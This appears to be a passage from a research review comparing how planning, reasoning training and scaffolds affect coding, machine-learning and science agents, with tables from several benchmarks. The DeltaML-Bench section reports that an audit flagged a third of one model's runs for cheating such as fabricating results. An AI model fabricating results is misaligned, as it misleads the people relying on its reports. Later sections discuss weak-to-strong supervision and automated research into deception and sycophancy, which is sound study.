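Liu and colleagues did include reasoning models, but tested a much more general kind of plan. The SWE-agent scaffold normally gives a model instructions to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch it and validate the patch. All four models solved fewer issues without these instructions. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini, a reasoning model, and Devstral-small, a model specialized in coding, but large for DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model. So reasoning training alone didn't make the instructions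 redundant. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to habits the models learned in training. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small followed much of the usual sequence without the instructions, while the DeepSeek models often went straight from reading code to patching it.

Some of R1's failures come from trouble operating the scaffold, which is a second reason it is a poor test case. When the researchers deleted only the instruction to reproduce the bug, R1 wrote malformed tool calls in 349 runs. Across the models, an incomplete plan could hurt performance more than having no plan. GPT-5 mini, for instance, relied heavily on validation to catch its bad patches and did worse when the plan left that step out.

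In the published version of this study, successful runs followed the standard plan significantly more closely for Devstral-small and R1, but not for DeepSeek-V3. Successful GPT-5 mini runs followed it slightly less closely, because the model skipped steps on easy issues and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. These correlations are weaker than Thangarajah and colleagues imply when they cite an earlier version of the study as evidence that success depends mainly on the quality of plans and adherence to them.

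### Training the planning into the model

If a plan helps because the executor plans badly, training the executor might make the borrowed plan unnecessary. Thangarajah and colleagues had GLM-4.7, another open model, plan and then carry out repairs in Claude Code on issues outside the test set. They kept the 576 runs that ended in a correct repair. They trained one copy of the 30-billion-parameter executor to imitate only the planning turns, and another to imitate both the planning and the execution turns.

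| Training of the executor | Without a plan | With its own plan | Planning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 48.2% | 5.4 points |
| Planning turns only | 53.8% | 53.2% | −0.6 points |
| Planning and execution turns | 52.8% | 55.8% | 3.0 points |

Training on planning turns alone recovered 11 of the 15 points that Sonnet's plans had added, though the model was tested without a plan. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that the model learned implicit planning, such as how to divide up the work and when to stop exploring. They say this copy gained nothing from writing a plan because, unlike the other copy, it had never seen how to use one.

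This account doesn't explain why the untrained executor, which had never seen those examples either, still gained 5.4 points from planning. Alternatively, the model may have learned to do during the repair what the planning phase used to provide. The other copy, whose training also covered execution, still gained 3.0 points (15 issues) from planning, which suggests that it had learned to do this only partly. Single runs aren't enough to establish a pattern this fine.

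The training also may not have taught planning. The planning data contain 14,162 turns, or about 25 per issue, and most were presumably spent searching and reading code, since writing eight steps takes only one turn. The model may have learned to find bugs with Claude Code's tools, or benefited from imitating any successful work of this kind. Thangarajah and colleagues leave to future work the controls that could distinguish these explanations: training on execution turns alone, on equal amounts of text, or on deliberately worsened plans.

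They did test whether the skill carries over to other scaffolds. Earlier open models had often failed this test. One model, fine-tuned on runs from the scaffold OpenHands, solved 49.7% of the issues in OpenHands but 20.4% in mini-swe-agent. Mini-swe-agent is a scaffold of about 100 lines that offers only a command line and has no planning phase. The table shows how the copy trained on planning and execution performed outside the version of Claude Code that produced its training data. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent with its own planning mode.

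| Scaffold | Untrained, without / with own plan | Trained, without / with own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, training version | 42.8% / 48.2% | 52.8% / 55.8% |
| Claude Code, newer version | – | 54.6% / 57.2% |
| OpenCode | 46.0% / 47.4% | 47.6% / 49.4% |
| mini-swe-agent | 35.4% / 37.2% | 39.2% / 42.4% |

Training helped everywhere, but the gain without a plan fell from 10.0 points in Claude Code to 3.8 in mini-swe-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. A general planning skill should have carried over better, so much of the improvement probably came from familiarity with Claude Code's tools and conventions. Such details can greatly affect scores. One of the OpenHands-trained models scored 8.4% in OpenCode mainly because the scaffold couldn't parse its tool calls.

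After training, the benefit of self-planning grew in the two unfamiliar scaffolds, by 0.4 points in OpenCode and 1.4 in mini-swe-agent, but shrank from 5.4 to 3.0 points in the version of Claude Code used in training. These results only partly support Thangarajah and colleagues' further argument that the benefit grew, which would confirm that planning was the main thing learned.

### Training machine-learning agents across scaffolds

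Machine-learning agents raise the same portability problem, and training them is slower because every attempt involves training another model. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) shortened the attempts by using smaller datasets. They used 60 Kaggle tasks to generate 848 synthetic ones with about 50 to 200 examples each, which cut the average running time of a program from 196 to 14 seconds. This made it practical to run reinforcement learning with GRPO on whole attempts of up to 20 turns.

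Zhou and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models in a simple loop of reasoning and acting. On 22 easier competitions from MLE-bench, the 30-billion-parameter model won medals in six (27.3%) after training, up from three (13.6%) before. The gain was uneven in scaffolds that run their own search over solutions. In AIRA, the same model's medal rate rose from 18.2% to 27.3%, but in AIDE it stayed at 13.6%. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless describe the trained models as better in every combination of scaffold and benchmark. On a separate benchmark of 62 competitions, run in that benchmark's own scaffold, the model's score relative to human competitors rose from 29.1 to 38.6 out of 100.

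Imitation transferred badly in the same test. A copy of the model trained on Claude Sonnet 4.5's solutions to the 60 original tasks fell to 7.3. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts may transfer better than imitating another model, though 60 tasks is a small training set for imitation.

It is hard to tell from these results whether the models improved at ideas or at implementation, because the reward covered both. Up to 40% of it was for correct formatting and a valid output file, and the rest depended on reaching score thresholds. The 30-billion-parameter model went from valid submissions in 68.2% of the 22 competitions to valid submissions in all of them, so better implementation accounts for at least part of the gain. Measuring the two separately requires one model to propose the idea and another to implement it.

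### A separate source of research ideas

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built such a pair in *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*. One model implements solutions to Kaggle competitions and can request help when its progress stalls. The request describes the problem, the attempts so far and the goal. A second model, the idea-giver, receives the request along with the code, logs and scores so far. It returns an assessment of the current approach, one next action and a reason. For a cracked-parts agent stuck at 0.64, the reply might be to stop tuning the learning rate and reweight the loss.

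The researchers tested the pair on 51 competitions from MLE-bench. They ran each task three times and converted scores to a scale on which the worst human entry gets 0 and the best gets 100. In the table, Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older model without extended reasoning, always implements the plan.

| Idea-giver | Average of three runs | Best of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 53.2 | 56.6 |
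| Claude Sonnet 3.5, prompted | 58.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained by reinforcement learning | 58.4 | 63.1 |

Sonnet gained 7.9 points on average when it received advice from another copy of itself. The implementer already had any knowledge in that advice, but a separate request to think about strategy brought it out. This is evidence that an explicit planning step can help a model without extended reasoning use what it knows.

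Some of the benefit came from the encouragement to continue. On 22 easier competitions, Sonnet averaged 69.7 alone and 68.7 when the idea-giver always replied that it had no suggestions. The average rose to 75.0 when the reply was always "Keep improving the performance of your solution", and to 80.1 with real ideas from Sonnet. The vague message therefore accounted for about half of the average gain, and a little over a third of the gain on the best of three runs, although Zhang and colleagues call its effect slight. The rest of the gain is a better estimate than the total of how much the content of the ideas helped.

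To train the idea-giver, Zhang and colleagues collected 1,000 moments from ten competitions when an implementer had asked for help. Qwen3-8B proposed several ideas for each, and an implementer with fixed weights tried every idea in a single step. An idea earned +1 if the score improved, 0 if it didn't or the code failed, and −1 if the reply had the wrong format. Training raised the best-of-three score from 56.6 for the prompted version to 63.1, an increase of 11.5%. The average score rose by 9.8%, to the same level as with Sonnet's advice.

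Here the training changed which kinds of ideas were suggested. Feature engineering, which means constructing better inputs for the classifier, rose from 13.4% to 20.9% of the ideas, and data preparation rose from 13.4% to 16.5%. Ideas about model architecture and training procedures became less common. The types that became more common were also the ones that had improved scores most often. However, the reward required an idea to work in one step, so the training may have favored ease of implementation as well as quality.

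A weaker implementer gained less from the same help. When Qwen3-8B wrote the code, the average rose from 25.4 without the trained idea-giver to 29.8 with it, a gain of 4.4 points, compared with 7.8 for Sonnet.

### Rewarding ideas by running them

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses two problems in training language models instead of Kaggle competitions. In the first, a model proposes changes to a program that trains a small language model for 25 minutes. The goal is a low validation loss, meaning few errors in predicting unseen text. In the second, it proposes changes to GRPO for a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the goal is high accuracy. A second model turns each idea into code, and an automated system runs the experiment.

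For the fixed-executor comparison, GPT-5 implemented 50 ideas from each source. Between 42% and 78% of the ideas ran and produced a result. Even Qwen3-235B, an open model, produced ideas that beat the starting programs. Its best results were an accuracy of 50.2%, against 48.0% for the baseline, and a loss of 3.238, against 3.255. These are the best results out of 50, so some of the small margins may be luck.

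The executor also affected which ideas got a fair test. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 implemented its own ideas for GRPO, 84% of them ran, compared with 42% when GPT-5 implemented the same ideas. Ranking idea sources under one executor therefore partly measures how well their ideas suit that executor, because an ambitious idea that crashes looks the same as a bad one.

Results from earlier experiments improved later ideas. Si and colleagues ran a search in which each round combined new ideas with variants of ideas that had beaten the baseline. Each model implemented its own ideas. Within ten rounds, the search found a method with 69.4% accuracy on the mathematics task, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. On the first problem, the best recipe reached a target loss in 19.7 minutes, down from 35.9, while the human record was 2.1 minutes. GPT-5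 found better ideas this way than by proposing the same number without seeing results. However, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving early, and only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search went on.

Reinforcement learning worked less well. Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to propose ideas. Each idea's reward was its measured accuracy or one divided by its loss, and ideas that failed to run received zero. The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds on the mathematics task and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds on the other task, but the best idea in each round showed no clear improvement.

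Even the higher averages are below the baselines, which would earn 0.480 and 0.307. Ideas that didn't run scored zero, which pulled the averages down, and a drop in the number of zeros may also explain the improvement. As a rough estimate, if every idea that ran had only matched the baseline, the rise on the mathematics task would mean that the share of ideas that ran had grown from 53% to 71%. The model could therefore have improved its average without finding an approach better than the baseline.

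The change in the proposals fits this explanation. At the start of training on the first problem, 51 of 128 proposals made one of two simple changes, either swapping one standard normalization layer for another or averaging the model's weights over the course of training. By the end, 119 of 128 did. A later study, *REI* (2026), found a similar collapse in a model trained to propose improvements to recommender systems, where changing the loss formula brings quick rewards and more ambitious changes may help only after further work.

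The model's reasoning also became shorter during training, whereas DeepSeek-R1's had grown longer. Ideas that followed longer reasoning ran successfully less often, which Si and colleagues suspect is because they were more complex. Training therefore discouraged long reasoning as well as failed runs. When the researchers added a bonus for longer reasoning, the reasoning stopped shrinking, but the reward no longer rose. A penalty for repeating earlier ideas kept the proposals varied without making them clearly better. The researchers ended these trials early, so neither remedy was fully tested.

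The Kaggle idea-giver may have done better because it trained on 1,000 different situations, so no single suggestion could work in all of them. Si and colleagues used one fixed prompt for each problem, and two safe ideas were enough to earn the reward. They also looked for the best of 128 ideas in a round, a measure that suffers more from a loss of variety than the best of three runs does. The executor's limits affect which ideas this kind of training rewards, and a more reliable executor might make longer thinking worthwhile.

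## Experiments that change the scaffold around the model

A scaffold can influence the choice of approach without anyone writing a plan, by having the model attempt a task in several ways, measuring the results and continuing from the best attempt. When Chan and colleagues released MLE-bench in October 2024, their best result came from o1-preview running in AIDE, a scaffold of this kind.

### How AIDE divides the choice

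AIDE searches a tree in which every node is a complete program for the competition. The model writes a program from scratch in a draft step, repairs one that crashed in a debug step, and changes one thing in the best working program so far in an improve step. Fixed rules in the scaffold determine which step comes next and which program it starts from. The model decides everything else, including which method a draft uses and which change is most likely to help.

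With this arrangement, measured scores do part of the choosing. Suppose AIDE requests five drafts for the cracked-parts task, and the model reweights the loss in 30% of its drafts. If the drafts are independent, the chance that at least one reweights the loss is

1 − (1 − 0.3)^5 = 0.83

AIDE will then build on that draft, as long as the validation scores are reliable. The search has raised the chance of ending up with the better approach from 30% to 83% without improving the model's judgment, though extra drafts don't help a model that never thinks of the loss. If longer reasoning had already raised the chance per draft to 60%, five drafts would bring it to 99%, and the search would add 39 points instead of 53. In that case, longer reasoning would be partly substituting for the search.

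Chan and colleagues also ran GPT-4o in OpenHands and MLAB, two general-purpose scaffolds where the model picks its own tools and no program manages a tree of solutions. The last column is the medal rate divided by the rate of valid submissions.

| Model and scaffold | Valid submissions | Medals | Medals per valid submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in MLAB | 44.3% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o in OpenHands | 52.0% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
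| GPT-4o in AIDE | 54.9% | 8.7% | 15.8% |
| o1-preview in AIDE | 82.8% | 16.9% | 20.4% |

GPT-4o submitted valid files almost as often in OpenHands as in AIDE, but its valid submissions won medals only about half as often in OpenHands. By this measure, switching from OpenHands to AIDE improved the solutions more than switching from GPT-4o to o1-preview did.

The search may not explain all of AIDE's better results. AIDE keeps prompting the model to improve its score until 24 hours have passed or it has produced 500 programs. In the other two scaffolds, the model often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to use the full time. MLAB runs also went wrong when the model opened files thousands of lines long and filled its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. AIDE's developers built it for Kaggle competitions, so it avoided many such problems.

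Even with AIDE, a single run missed many good solutions. Given eight attempts at each competition, o1-preview won at least one medal in 34.1% of competitions, double its single-attempt rate. GPT-4o gained less from more time in a single run, with its medal rate rising from 8.7% to 11.8% when the limit increased from 24 to 100 hours. The eight-attempt figure somewhat overstates performance because it counts a medal from any attempt, even if nobody could have known which one to submit.

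Chan and colleagues showed that the scaffold could greatly affect the performance of a model without reasoning training. They tested o1-preview only in AIDE, so their results don't show whether the scaffold has less effect on a model trained to reason.

### Search around GPT-5

*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) fills part of that gap by testing newer models. It has 48 tasks built from published machine-learning papers. The agent receives a paper, its code, its dataset and the reported result, and has to beat that result on one H100 GPU. The code is often messy, so an agent may have to repair the training program before it can test an idea.

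The researchers tested two models, each with the same two scaffolds. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, and Claude Sonnet 4 can work with or without extended thinking. The Modular scaffold, adapted from one by the evaluation organization METR, is an ordinary loop of prompting, generating and acting. The ARG scaffold, which the researchers' own group developed, explores a tree of solutions. It can follow several branches at once, return to earlier ones, analyze failures and choose which earlier results the model sees. Each combination had either four runs of up to six hours per task or two runs of up to twelve hours. The table shows the share of runs that beat the published result.

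| Model and time limit | Modular | ARG | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, 6 hours | 24.5% | 30.2% | 5.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 12 hours | 22.9% | 19.8% | −3.1 points |
| GPT-5, 6 hours | 9.4% | 33.9% | 24.5 points |
| GPT-5, 12 hours | 15.6% | 49.0% | 33.4 points |

GPT-5 gained far more from ARG than Claude did, whereas ARG should have added little if GPT-5's reasoning had replaced external search. More computation doesn't explain the gain. In the six-hour runs, GPT-5 used an average of 10.3 million tokens with ARG and 11.2 million without it, and it finished in 2.4 hours instead of 4.2. Doubling the Modular scaffold's time limit helped GPT-5 much less than switching to ARG did.

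These results count against the idea that extended reasoning fully replaces explicit planning in GPT-5 as configured here, but they don't show that ARG improved its choice of approach. GPT-5 did worse than Claude in the Modular scaffold. On the seven tasks about graphs and molecules, none of GPT-5's six-hour runs succeeded, compared with 17.9% of Claude's. With ARG, both models reached 17.9%. GPT-5 may have scored zero in the Modular scaffold because it failed to run the code or submit a result, and ARG includes up to 15 rounds of debugging. Moukpe and colleagues didn't remove ARG's components one at a time, so the gain could come from the search, the debugging or the memory.

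The success criterion may also favor search, because any improvement over the published number counts. Training results vary from run to run, so a scaffold that tries many variants has more chances to beat that number by luck. The average improvement is no better a guide to typical tasks, because the five best tasks accounted for between 58% and 98% of it, depending on the combination.

Cheating complicates the comparison for Claude. The researchers' audit flagged 33.3% of Claude's six-hour Modular runs for practices such as fabricating results, compared with 10.9% of GPT-5's. It flagged no ARG runs for either model. If every flagged run was scored as a failure, Claude succeeded in about 37% of its other Modular runs, compared with 30.2% of its ARG runs. ARG may therefore have helped Claude mainly by keeping it from cheating. But Claude may have cheated most on tasks it couldn't solve, in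 which case the 37% overstates how often it would have succeeded without cheating.

GPT-5 with ARG succeeded more often per run when given twelve hours instead of six. But four six-hour runs per task solved 62.5% of the tasks at least once, while two twelve-hour runs solved 56.2%. As in MLE-bench, starting new runs solved some tasks that longer runs did not.

### Choosing ablations without running them

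AIDE and ARG both give the model measured results to react to. *AblationBench* provides no measurements and scores only the model's choice of ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a method to find out how much that part contributes. In the cracked-parts example, an agent that has reweighted the loss and added new training images could retrain with the old loss while keeping the new images.

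Abramovich and Chechik (2025), in *AblationBench*, collected 83 machine-learning papers and cut each one off after the description of its method. The model proposes five ablations, and a panel of three language models judges which of them match the ones that the paper's own authors ran. Precision is the share of proposals that match, and recall is the share of the real ablations that the model found. Their combined score is

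F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The experiment compares two ways of obtaining the proposals. In the direct condition, the model receives the truncated paper in one prompt that asks it to reason step by step. In the agent condition, it works inside SWE-agent, where it can open files, run commands and revise its proposals before submitting them. All the models in the table except Llama are reasoning models.

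| Model | F1, direct prompt | F1, agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The agent loop didn't clearly help any model, and it sharply lowered the scores of two. GPT-OSS-120B found 49% of the real ablations when it received the paper directly, but 14% when it worked through SWE-agent. The model was the same in both conditions, so the scaffold must have interfered with its use of its ability to choose ablations.

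In the benchmark's other task, the model reads a complete conference submission and proposes two missing ablations, which the judges compare with the reviewers' requests. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.25 directly and 0.22 as an agent, and MiniMax-M2.5 fell only from 0.28 to 0.25. The submissions came as converted text, while the truncated papers in the first task averaged 4.2 source files each. The agents may have failed to find or read the relevant file in that task, although Abramovich and Chechik don't test this.

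Neither GPT-5.4, a strong reasoning model, nor Llama, which has no reasoning training, gained anything from an outside loop. GPT-5.4's result therefore doesn't by itself show that reasoning replaced the scaffold. The scaffold could add little for any model here, because the direct prompt already contained the whole paper and no ablation was run. The length of an agent's run also had almost no correlation with the score of its proposals.

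Ten doctoral students each planned ablations for one paper and reached an average F1 of 0.66, against 0.43 for GPT-5.4. The students picked their papers from a list of 15, which may have helped them. Models were better at proposing to remove a component than at finding a sensible replacement for it, and they often suggested changing numerical settings instead. Abramovich and Chechik also checked 105 proposals from GPT-5.4 for useful ablations that were not in the papers, and found only seven.

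### Eight sciences and two simple loops

The broadest comparison of models and scaffolds reaches almost the opposite conclusion from *DeltaML-Bench*. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 25,000 agent runs in eight domains. They report that the base model accounts for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the scaffold for 1.5%, and argue that progress will have to come from better models.

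They divide the domains by how much the agent has to discover:

- Four domains mostly require carrying out a known procedure: simulating molecules, building a model of a catalyst surface, training a predictor of material properties and operating a real atomic force microscope, which maps surfaces at the scale of nanometers.
- Three domains require forming and testing hypotheses: identifying a molecule from its spectra, identifying dissolved metals by adding reagents, and working out a hidden network of resistors from measurements.
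- Retrosynthesis, which means planning how to make a molecule from purchasable ingredients, falls in between.

The two scaffolds are ReAct and structured tool calling. In ReAct, the model writes its thoughts and its next action as ordinary text, and the scaffold extracts the action. In structured tool calling, the model requests tools through the provider's interface and isn't told to write a thought first. Both scaffolds then run the tool, add the result to the conversation and repeat. Neither includes a search program or a separate planning phase, so the 1.5% measures the effect of switching between two versions of the same loop. It doesn't contradict the large gains from AIDE and ARG.

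Of the three models, GPT-4o has no reasoning training, GPT-OSS-120B is a reasoning model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 can run with or without extended thinking. Ríos-García and colleagues ran Claude at a temperature of 0, which removes most randomness from the output. Anthropic's interface didn't accept that setting with extended thinking on, so the thinking was probably off.

The percentages come from a statistical model with two stages. First, each language model answered questions about every domain, some testing knowledge and some testing reasoning. The researchers converted the answers into ability scores with item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which

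chance of a correct answer = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the language model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak models, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The second stage predicts success in the agent runs from these abilities, the task, the scaffold and the length of the tool descriptions. The 41.4% is the share attributed to the reasoning scores. With only three language models, those scores can also reflect any other difference between the models, such as training on tool use.

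The second stage applies the same scaffold adjustment to every language model, so if a scaffold helps one model and hurts another, the two effects partly cancel out. The researchers compared eight versions of the statistical model, and none lets the scaffold's effect vary by language model, although their detailed scores show that it did. The table averages those scores over all 17 combinations of domain and difficulty, weighting each equally.

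| Model | ReAct | Structured tool calling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4% | 32% |

The scaffold made little difference on average for Claude and GPT-4o, but it made a large difference for GPT-OSS-120B, the only model that was certainly reasoning. On the catalyst surfaces, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded in every run with structured tool calling and in none with ReAct. The most likely cause is trouble with ReAct's text format, which is a failure of execution. The same model's performance collapsed in a similar way in SWE-agent. This shows that a model's performance can still depend on its scaffold after reasoning training.

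Claude's small average difference between scaffolds comes from the three hypothesis-driven domains, where it averaged 48% with ReAct and 37% with structured tool calling. In the other five, it averaged about 55% with either. Experts who labeled the steps in 773 runs by hand marked 240 planning statements in Claude's ReAct runs and 34 in its tool-calling runs. If extended thinking was off, ReAct gave Claude a place to reason that it otherwise lacked, and this helped only where the agent had to work out what to try. If extended reasoning replaces explicit planning, the 11-point advantage should shrink once thinking is on. Running Claude in both scaffolds with thinking on and off would be a direct version of the two-by-two test, with ReAct's written thoughts in place of the planning phase.

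Comparing difficulty levels gives a rough test of whether supplying a plan helps. In both scaffolds, Claude always succeeded on the easiest microscope tasks, where the instructions specify every scan setting, and never on the hardest, where they give only the objective. But the harder tasks also require more analysis, so the missing procedure isn't the only difference. In molecular simulation, the agent is given the protocol at the easier level and has to choose it at the harder one. From the easier level to the harder one, Claude's score fell from 80% to 60% with structured tool calling but rose from 53% to 70% with ReAct.

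### How the agents used evidence

Final scores can't show whether an agent tested its ideas or guessed well, so Ríos-García and colleagues also examined the runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled the steps of each sampled run as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments or commitments, then drew links between them, such as a test leading to evidence or evidence contradicting a hypothesis. A program searched these graphs for patterns such as an untested claim, which is a hypothesis with no link to a test.

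Agents left evidence unused in 68% of runs and made an untested claim in 53%. Contrary evidence led them to revise a hypothesis in only 26% of runs. In one run, an agent retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, but guessed without consulting it. In another, the agent noticed that the spectrum predicted for its proposed molecule was wrong and submitted the molecule anyway.

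These failures concern how an agent chooses its approach after the first decision. An agent working on the cracked parts might start by tuning the learning rate, see that twenty values make no difference, and try a twenty-first. A good initial plan would prevent this only if its first approach were the right one.

However, the 68% is the share of runs with at least one unused piece of evidence, so long runs are more likely to count. If an agent overlooks 5% of its results at random, a run with 20 results has a 64% chance of containing at least one it didn't use. The labeling rules also treat every tool output as evidence, even a message confirming that a file was copied. This may be why the rate was highest (82%) in the procedural domains, where much of the output needs no interpretation, and lowest (60%) in the hypothesis-driven ones. The 26% is less affected by this problem, although an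 agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the structure of reasoning is similar across models. Their own figures show some large differences.

| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence unused | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Untested claim | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Revision after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
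| No revision at any point | 57% | 78% | 82% |

Claude, the most successful model, revised its hypotheses after contrary evidence about twice as often as GPT-4o and three times as often as GPT-OSS-120B. The last column doesn't establish that reasoning models revise less. The analysis covers only ReAct runs, because those contain written thoughts, and GPT-OSS-120B almost always failed in ReAct. An agent that can't operate its tools gathers little evidence to use or ignore. A reasoning model may also weigh evidence in a separate chain of thought that the scaffold doesn't save, in which case the graph would wrongly show that the model ignored the evidence.

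The figures therefore come from models that were mostly working without extended reasoning, or from a reasoning model in a scaffold that didn't suit it. They show that such agents often change course badly, but not that the problem persists with longer thinking.

### Starting from part of a successful run

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether extra context could correct the failures. They replayed part of an earlier successful run on the same task, then let the agent continue as if it had taken those steps itself. They replayed either the first one or two steps or all but the last one or two, including the thoughts, the tool calls and fresh results from the tools. For comparison, they did the same with failed runs. They used tasks that agents solved in 20% to 80% of ordinary attempts.

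Giving the agent one or two successful steps was enough to raise its success rate in predicting material properties. In retrosynthesis and in identifying molecules and dissolved metals, success rose only when the agent received nearly the whole run, which left it little to decide. Ríos-García and colleagues say that the poor reasoning patterns persisted even then, but the experiment's main results are success rates, which did improve.

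Bad context had the opposite effect. When agents inherited most of a failed run, their success rate dropped to 12% or less in identifying molecules or metals, but stayed at 40% or above in predicting material properties. The agents struggled to abandon mistaken work that appeared to be their own, much like the models Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues tested by inserting correct solutions into the models' reasoning.

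A supplied opening helped in Zhou and Li's number puzzle because it determined most of the solution. When an agent has to identify an unknown metal, the first reagent only narrows the possibilities, and the right second reagent depends on the color of the result. A plan written before the first test can at most list a response to each possible result, and an agent that ignores its results won't follow it. For tasks like this, the relevant comparison is between a scaffold that reviews the approach after every result and a reasoning model that does so by itself.

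## Research agents left to plan for themselves

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of the reasoning model Claude Opus 4.6 a research problem and tools for running experiments, but no prescribed order of work. The agents decided for themselves when to propose an idea, test it, train a model or change course. They scored far higher than two researchers who had spent a week on the problem. However, each agent also received a different starting direction, and this help in choosing an approach explains a good part of the result. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that reasoning agents need no outside planning.

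### The problem and the result

In weak-to-strong supervision, a strong model learns a task from labels that a weaker model supplies. The setup imitates a future in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. Here the weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student had 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chat replies is better. The teacher makes mistakes, and a student that copies its labels faithfully learns the mistakes too. A good method gets the student to outperform its teacher, which the researchers measured as the performance gap recovered:

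PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, a PGR of 0.23 would mean a student accuracy of 64.6%, and 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 in computing and model fees. They shared findings on a forum, exchanged code and sent predictions to a server that returned the PGR. The comparison was uneven because the researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents started with code for those methods and could invent new ones.

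Some of the agents' successes are hard to classify as better choices or better execution. One of their methods trained the student on the half of the labels that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at half the learning rate, and scored 0.68. A method that the researchers tuned also trained on confident labels but scored at most 0.23. If approaches are defined broadly, the two methods are the same approach carried out with different skill, but under a narrower definition the second stage of training is a new choice.

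### Free planning and fixed workflows

Wen and colleagues compared free planning with a prescribed workflow only while developing the system. The workflow told agents to propose ideas, generate plans, write code, run a quick test, train in full, analyze the results and start again. Agents performed worse with this workflow than without one. The researchers give no scores and say they did not validate the comparison at full scale. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, omits that caution and reports that giving the agents too much structure "hurt their progress badly".

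Wen and colleagues attribute the result to the timing of the steps. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, the workflow still made the agent plan and start full training. An agent without fixed steps could run a quick test of the assumption first. For the cracked parts, it might count the cracks that the current classifier misses before spending an hour on a new loss function.

Writing a plan was only one of the six steps, so the comparison doesn't show that plans caused the harm. The free agents could also write plans at any time, and Wen and colleagues report no test at different levels of reasoning effort.

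Another development trial came closer to testing an upfront plan. Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began, and agents working from that pool made much slower progress than agents with only vague directions. Many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice, and agents committed to them wasted computing time they would otherwise have redirected after early bad results. The pool also leaned toward a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Si and colleagues similarly found that GPT-5 proposed better ideas when it could see earlier results. Both findings favor planning during the work over planning before it, though Wen and colleagues again give no numbers.

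They also argue against search programs that choose the next idea by score alone. If a badly chosen setting makes training break down, such a program uses only the poor score and may abandon a good approach. An agent that reads the training log can correct the setting and try again. By this argument, a model that manages its own search is less likely to reject a good approach because it was badly executed.

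OpenAI advises against prompting GPT-5.3 Codex for an upfront plan, which also favors letting agents plan for themselves. But OpenAI gave this advice out of concern that the model would stop early, and it is practical guidance rather than experimental evidence.

### What the starting directions added

The full-scale experiment compared two teams of nine agents, one with starting directions and one without. The directions were deliberately vague. According to Anthropic, one agent's prompt recommended interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another's recommended reweighting the data.

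| Who did the research | Final PGR |
|---|---|
| Two researchers tuning published methods | 0.23 |
| Nine agents without starting directions | just under 0.69 |
| Nine agents with different starting directions | 0.97 |

The team without directions still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers did. Directions added at least 0.28 to the score, or about two fifths of the agents' total lead of 0.74. This estimate is rough because each condition had only one team and Anthropic gives the score without directions only as "almost triple" the human one.

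To see how the directions helped, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven families, such as self-training, data filtering and changes to the loss function. They then measured the variety of ideas at each point with Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ p × log₂ p, summed over all families

where p is the share of active agents working on a family. Nine agents in nine different families give 3.17 bits, and nine agents in one family give 0. Without directions, the agents soon crowded into a few families, especially self-training. With directions, they stayed more spread out.

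Running more copies of a model doesn't reliably solve this problem. If each of nine agents independently has only a 2% chance of choosing an approach, all nine will miss it 83% of the time. A shared forum could narrow the search further, since one agent's early success may draw in the others. A vague direction from a person can lead an agent to try an approach it would rarely choose by itself, even if that person doesn't know which approach is best.

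### A follow-up with human ideas

A study from August 2026 makes the directions look less important. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, to find training methods that reduce ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception and sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong). Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults.

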